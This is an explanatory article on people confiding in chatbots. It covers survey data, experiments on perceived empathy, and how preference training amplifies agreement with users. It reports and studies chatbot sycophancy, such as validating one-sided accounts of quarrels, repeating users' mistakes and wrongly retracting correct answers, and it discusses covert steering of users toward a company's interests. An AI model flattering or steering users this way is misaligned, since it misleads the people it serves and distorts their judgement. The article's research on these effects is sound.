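# Chatbots as confidants and the influence users do not notice

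## What confiding in a chatbot means and how many people do it

A confidant is someone a person tells private matters to and turns to for comfort or advice. People have long confided in friends, relatives, clergy and therapists. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many have also confided in chatbots, programs that can converse on almost any subject. Researchers now study how the replies affect people's judgement and whether people notice.

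Imagine that Ruth has quarrelled with her brother, Tom. They had agreed to split the cost of a party for their father's seventieth birthday, but Tom pulled out a week beforehand. Ruth told him, in front of their parents, that he had always been selfish. Two days later he still hasn't answered her messages, and late in the evening she types the whole story into a chatbot and asks whether she was right. Her account is honest, but it gives only her side. She mentions the deposit she had already paid but not that Tom lost some of his work in the spring, because that doesn't seem relevant to her. The chatbot's reply may slightly influence whether she rings him tomorrow or waits for an apology.

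The chatbot is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. That training alone produces a poor conversation partner, so the company behind the chatbot has people compare replies and mark the better ones, then trains the model further to make replies of that kind more likely. The company also writes standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user usually never sees. These can set the tone, rule out certain topics or favour a product. The exchange feels to Ruth like a conversation between two parties, but the company has shaped the chatbot's side in advance. The model's only information about the quarrel is what she has typed.

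### Agreement, persuasion and steering

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. A reply that calls Tom selfish and Ruth entirely justified is sycophantic, because a one-sided account cannot support so firm a verdict. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives a similar example, in which a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing from one partner only. Researchers call it social sycophancy when a chatbot excessively affirms a person's actions, perspective or self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a mistaken factual claim. Agreement and warmth are not sycophantic in themselves. Ruth may be right, and a chatbot can be kind about how upset she is and still ask what Tom might say.

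Persuasion is a change in someone's belief, attitude or intention caused by what another party says. The term is neutral, so a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking has persuaded them. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's judgement instead of engaging it, for instance through deception or guilt. In ordinary use, the word also implies that the manipulator has an aim. Steering is influence on a person's thinking that they do not recognise as influence, whether or not anyone intended it. If the reply describes Tom's withdrawal as part of "a pattern", and a week later Ruth uses the word to her mother as though it were her own observation, that is steering, even if no one at the company has any interest in Ruth's family. A clumsy attempt to make her feel guilty that she saw through at once would be attempted manipulation but not steering.

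These terms help to separate two risks that public discussion often merges. One is that the chatbot hardens a view the user already holds, as when Ruth arrives fairly sure that she was right and leaves certain of it. The other is that the chatbot moves the user toward a view that someone else prefers. Ruth might arrive undecided and leave convinced that she should stop speaking to Tom and talk things over with the chatbot every evening, which would suit a company that earns more when she uses it more.

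Hardening and movement toward another party's view have different causes. The first needs only a model whose training rewarded agreement, even if nobody wants anything from Ruth in particular. The second needs a slanted model, and the slant may come from the company's instructions or from training. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from flattering users and still have it lead them toward the company's opinions. Removing the slant might not stop the chatbot from telling everyone in a quarrel that they were right. The risks may also combine if a user who finds that the chatbot agrees with her becomes more willing to accept its next suggestion.

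### Six per cent of conversations

The number of people in Ruth's position depends heavily on what one counts. Companies can count conversations, as Anthropic did with a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one per user left roughly 639,000. An automated classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?"

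Four subjects made up 76% of these: health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Most of the rest were about parenting, personal development, law, ethics and spirituality. Ruth's question falls under relationships, the subject that drew the most sycophantic replies in the study. About 4,500 of the 37,657 conversations were about relationships, or roughly one in every 140 Claude conversations.

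This measures guidance, which only partly overlaps with confiding. A person who describes a bad day and wants only sympathy has confided, but is not counted because they did not ask what to do. Someone asking which of two job offers to accept is counted, even if they disclosed nothing private. Claude's users are also an unusual group. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of American adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 6% said they used Claude and 44% ChatGPT.

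People already used the two products differently in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published usage studies on the same day. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge* that computer programming accounted for 36% of Claude's use and 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. More than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work, up from 53% in June 2024. That figure is a poor measure of confiding because it also includes things like requests for recipes, but it suggests that a count like Anthropic's might be higher on ChatGPT.

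### How a small share of conversations can involve many people

Surveys count people, usually those who say they have ever done something, and their results can differ widely from a count of conversations. Suppose 100 users each hold 50 conversations in a year, and 300 of the 5,000 conversations, or 6%, include a request for personal guidance. Those 300 could come from six users who talk about nothing else, from 40 users who each ask seven or eight times, or from all 100 users asking three times each. A company that counts conversations would get 6% in every case, while a survey of whether people have ever sought such guidance would get 6%, 40% or 100%.

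Even if a small share of messages is personal, they can add up because people use chatbots so often. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 study, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user per week. If one message in a hundred touched on something personal, the average user would send about thirteen of these a year.

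Data on young Americans suggest that a large minority of those who use AI confide in it, most of them only occasionally. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Five percent did so daily, 8% weekly, 10% monthly and 14% less often. The share who had done so rose with age, from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

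### Why the surveys disagree

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reported much lower figures than that 37%. In its survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, 12% said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Part of the gap arises because Common Sense Media's percentage is a share of AI users. As a share of all the children in its sample, it falls to about 32%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions. A teenager who once typed a complaint about a friend has discussed a personal problem, but may not think of it as getting emotional support. Common Sense Media also offered frequencies as low as less than once a month, which makes it easier to report a single occasion, and its definition of AI included more than chatbots.

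Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only 49% of adults use chatbots at all, so that 10% is about one in five chatbot users. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, one in five get emotional support this way, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

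Broader survey questions produce much larger numbers. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. "Advice" presumably includes practical questions as well as personal ones, so the 68% is best treated as an upper limit on the share who confide in AI. Common Sense Media's earlier *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, but only about one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that ranged from emotional support to role-play.

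Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. That is nearly three times Pew's 10%, but it covers more than what Ruth did. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 53% of a sample of these people sought advice about dealings with other people and 50% discussed personal problems. Half of 27% is about 14%, so the share who did what Ruth did is close to Pew's result.

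Other surveys of young Americans that ask about support or distress also report percentages in the teens. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a finding from The Rithm Project that 18% of teenagers use AI for "personal and relational support". It also cites a survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, in which about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed mental health concerns with generative AI. That share is low for a group with more need than most, perhaps because the question named mental health outright. In a survey by the research institute RAND, 19% of adolescents and young adults said they turn to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from about 13% in early 2025, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

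Outside the United States, estimates vary more. YouGov (2026) found that 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reported an Ipsos BVA poll in which nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. The European poll's young sample and broad wording both raise its figure.

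Probably between one in ten and one in seven US adults have used a chatbot as a confidant, and the share is higher among the young. These figures will soon be out of date. In Common Sense Media's latest survey, from October 2026, 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion for any purpose (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

The two kinds of evidence agree better on what people bring to chatbots. Health came first in Anthropic's count, and it comes ahead of feelings in the surveys. Among young AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 57% had asked about their health or body, 49% had asked about decisions on their future, 40% had practised conversations or social skills, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Pew found that 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support.

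For most people, the chatbot is one adviser among several. Only 5% of the children in the Common Sense Media survey would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first; 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The true share is likely higher, since some people may not have mentioned it. Some users told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

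### Company data that outsiders cannot check

Records of actual conversations should be better evidence than surveys, which depend on memory and candour, but AI companies hold nearly all of those records. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reported on the AI Observatory, a project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab. Its researchers complain that the companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Reuel said. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write fiction, makes the same complaint and adds that recent company reports did not mention erotic or pornographic content.

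The companies cite privacy. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses AI assistants to group and summarise millions of conversations, so that no employee has to read them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing only aggregates in its Signals data series: "We share patterns, not people." The concern is serious. Ruth would not want a stranger to read what she wrote about Tom, and removing her name would not help much if the stranger knew the family.

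The AI Observatory instead pools conversations that users agreed to share: 24,521 of them, from 5,000 users and 52 models, recorded between 2023 and 2025. Researchers can use this collection to show that use differs from one model to another, which they cannot do with a single company's report. But it is weak evidence about confiding, because people who know that researchers will read their chats have good reason to leave out quarrels and illnesses. WildChat, the public collection used in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, asked users to consent twice to publication. Some disclosed sensitive things anyway, but its users probably had more technical skill than most.

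Anthropic's study includes results that reflect badly on the company, such as sycophancy in relationship conversations, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies publish only what flatters them. But outside researchers still cannot check the 6% figure. One Claude model sorted the conversations, and staff checked by hand only a small set of results, from conversations that users had given permission to review. A researcher who wanted to widen the definition to include people who confide without asking for advice could not rerun the count.

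## Why people feel understood by a chatbot

When Ruth sends her account of the quarrel, a reply appears within seconds. It might open with sympathy, go over the main facts (she had paid the deposit, Tom pulled out with a week to go, he hasn't answered since) and add that anyone in her place would feel let down. Ruth feels a little better and writes that Tom did something similar two Christmases ago, and that she is always the one who organises things. The next reply includes those details, so it fits her more closely than the first, and she keeps writing.

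Psychologists described this sequence between people long before chatbots could take part in it. In the 1980s, Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that two people grow close when one discloses something personal and comes to believe that the other understands it, accepts it and cares. Psychologists now call that belief perceived responsiveness, and it is roughly what people mean when they say they feel understood. People can misjudge whether they are understood. A husband may know exactly what is troubling his wife but respond so clumsily that she feels alone, while a stranger who nods at the right moments can seem to understand while thinking about something else. The feeling depends on the signals the speaker receives, and a chatbot can produce many of those signals in text.

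### ELIZA

Very crude signals are sometimes enough to make people feel understood. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and turned it into a question or a prompt. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed that her brother was ignoring her, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. People's readiness to confide in such a simple program disturbed him.

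Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an experiment in which an MIT Media Lab team told some of 300 participants that a mental health chatbot was empathetic, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Half of them then talked to a program built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to ELIZA. Most people's experience matched what they had been told with GPT-3, but not with ELIZA. The team attributes this to a feedback loop in which someone who expects kindness writes warmly and the language model replies in the same tone, which ELIZA could not do.

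### What the replies contain

Restating what the user wrote is still central to how chatbots offer support, though today's chatbots do much more than reword a sentence. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) breaks supportive messages down into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice and asking a question. It compares replies from six models with replies from people, all to Reddit posts seeking support. Depending on the model, 95 to 100% of the AI replies paraphrased something in the post, and 89 to 96% validated the writer's feelings.

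The tactics also came in a fairly fixed order. A typical AI reply began with paraphrase and validation, sometimes after a line of sympathy. It might then praise the person's strength before moving on to advice and information. In the first of the study's two samples, about nine in ten AI replies followed that opening pattern, compared with 61% of the replies that the researchers hired people to write.

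Readers gave the AI replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. This gap is slightly smaller than the average in Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues' review *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), where all 19 comparisons favoured AI and the pooled effect size was 0.54. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores; about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

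A reply built from a template can make Ruth feel understood because she reads only her own, and it mentions the deposit and her father's birthday. She can't see that the chatbot used the same template for somebody else's quarrel.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton gives a mundane explanation for why the formula works. When hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their average comes close to the truth because individual errors cancel out. A language model has learned from a vast number of human attempts at consolation, and Thornton thinks its output is a similar kind of average, without any one writer's clumsiness.

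The average leaves out some things a good friend would do. In the first sample, the three models asked a question in roughly 1%, 6% and 11% of their replies. A single reply to a forum post is not a fair test of curiosity, since the poster can't answer. Still, the high ratings suggest that a chatbot can make people feel understood without finding out anything they left out, such as how Tom's year has been. Validation can also become a judgment. One of the researchers' examples of validation, "You're not overreacting", would take a position on Ruth's quarrel.

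### Who wrote the reply, and who people think wrote it

In many of these comparisons the readers didn't know who had written what, but Ruth knows that she is typing to a chatbot. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the words from the effect of who readers think wrote them. Participants described a difficult situation of their own. Some then received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat and others from a person without special training. Within each group, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a human had, whether or not it was true.

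The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. According to the authors' university, USC (2024), the two effects were about the same size and essentially cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that participants given correct labels felt equally heard by the AI and by people. This result suggests that a chatbot would make Ruth feel about as understood as a well-meaning stranger would, and late in the evening she may not have such a person to talk to.

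Yin and colleagues also asked outside raters what set the AI's messages apart. The raters found that the messages offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. But limiting advice is probably not essential, because the models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested gave advice in more than half of their replies and still scored well. The penalty for the AI label was smaller among people who felt positive about AI, so it may shrink as people get used to chatbots.

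*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but people who thought a human had written theirs found it more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones after reading it. Their ratings fell if they even suspected that the human had used AI to help. The difference between the labels held across several models and across replies of different lengths and speeds. It came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's emotions and caring about them.

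The title of Scimex's press notice on this research, *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, overstates the results. Participants rated the replies as empathetic whether they were labelled as human or AI, though less so when they thought an AI was responsible. The exchanges were also brief, and the studies had no human-written replies for comparison, so they measure how much the AI label lowers perceived empathy but not how a chatbot compares with a person.

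In some settings, people rate advice only slightly lower when they are told it came from an AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, AI advice labelled as AI averaged 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality, while human advice labelled as human averaged 3.64. AI advice averaged 4.13 when participants thought a human had written it, but the overall effect of the label did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

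The two sets of results may be compatible. Festor and colleagues' participants rated advice about someone else's break-up, using texts the researchers had picked for sounding most human, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants read replies to their own troubles. Authorship probably matters more to people who are upset, and most when the reply claims to share their feelings. Neither result shows whether a label makes a chatbot less persuasive.

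### Preferring a person, but rating the AI higher

Most experiments assign people a reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human and an AI, both honestly labelled. Across four studies, participants picked the human 57 to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, and in the three studies that measured feeling heard separately, they also felt more heard by the AI.

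The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI led by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. Against a hand-picked set that included replies from trained crisis responders, the lead fell to 0.21. In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen, and the AI led by 0.26. This result is harder to interpret because each person rated the AI on a problem they had been willing to take to an AI. People may have kept their most painful problems for humans, which would have made the human writers' task harder.

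In all of this research, the human replies came from strangers, a gap that Wenger and colleagues acknowledge. No participant got a reply from an old friend who knew their family.

### How feeling understood leads to saying more

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) examines the sequence from disclosure to closeness in two experiments with mostly young Italian adults. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version of the chatbot had instructions to be warm and empathetic, another had instructions to be factual, and a third kept its default setting. According to *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026), people who talked to the warm version found it more empathetic, felt a greater sense of belonging and thought it more capable of emotion. The default version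 did about as well as the factual one, so the warm instructions made the difference.

The second experiment, with 158 people, varied the topic as well as the tone. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones from a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. People disclosed more when asked personal questions. Those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. Tone still mattered more than topic. The researchers controlled the tone and the questions but only measured disclosure and responsiveness, so they inferred the order of those steps from a statistical model. Some participants may have felt understood first and opened up as a result, as Ruth did.

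*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 492 students in Germany took turns answering questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by real students and some by a language model playing invented students. When participants believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-picture scale). Labelling the partner as an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but participants still felt closer to the partner at the end than at the start.

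The AI probably had an advantage because the invented students revealed more about themselves, and participants revealed more in return. The result therefore applies less to Ruth, whose chatbot has no biography to share. None of the AI replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample contained any self-disclosure either. The finding applies more to companion apps, whose characters can have a made-up past. It is also hard to reconcile with the Italian study, in which participants' own disclosure did not reliably predict how close they felt.

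Giving a chatbot a human name may make people more talkative even when the name doesn't fool them. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults had two scripted conversations about their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one partner as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant, but both were the same chatbot. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were machines. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. The experiment was small, so these results are only hints.

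### The reasons users give

People who confide in chatbots often give practical reasons. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for mental health, sexual health and relationships. Participants repeatedly mentioned cost, including one who wrote that they would rather have a therapist in all cases but that AI was "free, full stop". Others had friends who would not understand, or lived among people who disapproved of them. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area thought a chatbot would judge her less than the people around her. Another participant had asked a chatbot about sexuality because they had not yet come out. Some valued the affirmation that other people get from friends, while others found it off-putting and described the chatbot as "too pro-me".

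LGBTQ+ participants had few alternatives, but they were about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given relationship scenario. That estimate is shaky because the comparison group had only 13 people. Some LGBTQ+ participants were afraid of leaving a record. People who can't tell their family something have a strong reason to tell a chatbot, but they also have the most to lose if the conversation gets out.

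Constant availability is the other obvious attraction. Desmond Ong, the psychologist behind the review of 19 comparisons, told the Association for Psychological Science that he could text an AI at two in the morning and that it is "never tired". Users also don't have to worry about being a burden. Ruth might hesitate to ring a friend about Tom for the third time in a week, but she has no reason to feel that way about messaging a chatbot.

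People feel less embarrassed with a chatbot partly because it is not a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*, interviewed 21 American users, and almost all of them regarded AI empathy as a simulation. Most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because it was only a computer program and he would not feel embarrassed. But one woman said she would be less willing to discuss her trauma with something that seemed robotic.

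Whatever they thought of the simulation, almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. They felt understood when a reply went deeper than what they had said or referred to something from an earlier conversation. The interviews show that people can feel understood by a chatbot even when they know what it is, but not how common this is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in one.

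### Whether the understanding has to be real

Hardly anyone in the academic debate thinks that a chatbot feels sorry for Ruth. The disagreement is about whether that matters if she feels better. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, argue that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because they lack some human biases. People tire of other people's troubles and sympathise more easily with people they love than with strangers.

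The evidence for short-term relief is fairly strong. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), an experiment on support after verbal harassment, reports that participants felt more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83, an effect size of 1.15) and more heard after reading replies from a language model than after reading replies from human experts. Feeling able to cope doesn't mean a person will cope, but it still has some value for someone who has just been abused. Stanford Social Innovation Review described experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness over a day and over a week. Some of the benefit may come from putting a trouble into words. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite earlier research in which a 25-minute emotional conversation helped people whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

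Someone who can't afford a therapist and can't talk to their family may realistically have no support without a chatbot. Thornton responds that people with good human support would probably need AI less. That may well be right, but it does little to help people who lack such support now.

Critics reply that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a co-author of the nine labelling studies, has argued that a person who gives time and attention shows the other person that they matter, which a program cannot do. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) makes the related argument that real empathy helps the recipient predict future closeness and commitment. If a friend stays on the phone with Ruth for an hour, Ruth learns that she could probably ring again next month or ask for help with the party, which she cannot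 learn from an hour with a chatbot.

The critics have a weaker argument if they assume that people will notice the missing effort. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, even though the replies were accurately labeled. They may have been judging how much work such a reply would have taken a person. Either way, replies that seemed to take more effort made them feel more heard.

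Users' reactions can't show what a chatbot is doing when it produces such a reply. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) makes this point about the labelling experiments, in which the words stayed the same and only people's beliefs about the source changed.

How much it matters that the feeling of being understood came from a chatbot depends on what the person does with it. If Ruth wants to calm down before bed, the feeling itself is the benefit, and its source matters little. The source matters much more if she takes the feeling as a sign that the chatbot has grasped the quarrel, and therefore trusts its opinion of Tom. Feeling understood by a friend is a fairly reliable sign of this, because a friend who can describe Ruth's position well usually knows some of the background. A chatbot's accurate paraphrase shows only that it has processed what she typed. Her message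 did not mention Tom's lost work, and she could feel completely understood by a reply that took no account of it.

One of the women Cao and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. She was happy for a chatbot to agree with her while she vented, but she doubted it would be good for it to take her side in a dispute with her husband. She would prefer it to be "a little neutral" in that case.

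## How training makes a chatbot take the user's side

Suppose the chatbot could send Ruth one of two replies, both of which begin by acknowledging how upsetting the week has been. The agreeing reply then tells her that Tom behaved selfishly and that she was right to say so. The questioning reply asks whether Tom gave a reason for pulling out, and how her words might have sounded to him in front of their parents. A language model that has only learned to predict text could produce either, because people write both kinds of message to their friends. There is good evidence that further training often makes the agreeing reply more likely.

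### From raters' choices to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training method in three phases. The company first trains the model on examples of good replies, so that it answers messages instead of continuing them. Next, people choose between pairs of its replies, and the company uses their choices to train a preference model, a separate model that scores replies to messages. Finally, the chatbot writes replies to many messages, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

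The preference model stands in for the human raters because they could never read everything the chatbot writes during training. It also shares their limitations. A rater who compared the two replies to Ruth would know no more about Tom than the chatbot does, and might well find the reply that agrees with her kinder.

To turn choices into scores, companies commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

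P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B. The scores of the two replies are r_A and r_B, where r stands for "reward". The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any number into a probability (e is a constant, about 2.718). If the two replies have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A leads by one point, it gives about 73%, and by three points, about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

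The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between the scores from how often raters prefer one reply. If they prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, its score is only slightly higher, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, where ln is the natural logarithm.

### How a slight preference grows

A chatbot that training pushed only toward high scores might end up repeating a few phrases that happened to score well. It might also drift into writing so unlike the rated replies that the scores no longer meant much. Companies therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this phase. Rafailov and colleagues give the distribution of replies that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

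π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is one possible reply to a given message, π₀(y) is the probability that the model would have given it before this phase, π(y) is the probability that training aims for, and r(y) is the reply's score. exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one works out the right side for every possible reply and then scales the results to add up to 1. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the earlier model and gives the scores less influence.

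If Ruth's two replies are the only possible ones and began equally likely, β determines how strongly training favours the agreeing one. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by a β of 0.1 gives 2.0, and e^2.0 is about 7.4, so the agreeing reply becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the questioning one, or about 88% to 12%. With β = 0.05 it is about 55 times as likely, or 98% to 2%. With β = 1 the chatbot would match the raters, at 55% to 45%. Raters with so slight a preference would hardly think of themselves as favouring flattery, yet a chatbot trained on their choices could agree nearly every time.

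These figures are illustrative, and no company has published similar ones for a product. A real chatbot can give countless replies, their scores also reflect accuracy and clarity, and training only approximates the ideal distribution. The result also depends on the earlier model. If it had given Ruth the agreeing reply 1% of the time, the same gap with β = 0.1 would raise that to only 7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that light training pressure makes a chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and less often if they score lower. Under heavy pressure, the average predicts the effect less reliably because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the rest.

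The researchers then tested how often agreeing replies score higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion or objection from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. In a further test, a chatbot wrote several candidate replies and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of candidates, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others.

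The scores favoured correction on most of these questions, which is somewhat reassuring, but anyone could look up the answers. Whether Ruth was too harsh with her brother is a matter of judgement, so a rater has much less to base a score on.

### What raters reward

Researchers had already suspected that human raters were a cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account based on the raters' actual choices. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet if asked. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are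 you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from human comparison data that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in Ruth's example is about right.

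Anthropic's own preference model could also favor replies that agreed with a mistaken user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and used the preference model that had helped to train Claude 2 to score replies that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. This was a severe test, since the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score.

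Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained to score well on this preference model in the last phase of its training, but choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made other forms less common. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before that phase, so the raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation. The text and example replies it had learned from earlier probably contributed.

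In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to blaming the raters, which is that users are often right, and a rater who prefers agreement in those cases is doing the job properly. They scored how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons, and sorted the comparisons by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Most often, the preferred and rejected replies were equally agreeable.

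Much of the preference for agreement appeared when users were right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But the results are less reassuring for someone like Ruth. When users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The gap was only 3.4 points in the Anthropic collection, and in Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

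Chatbot Arena voters usually judge replies to their own messages, which may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement should have the greatest advantage when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They did not test this, but it is plausible because Ruth would be rating a judgment of herself, while a hired rater would have no stake in whether Tom was selfish.

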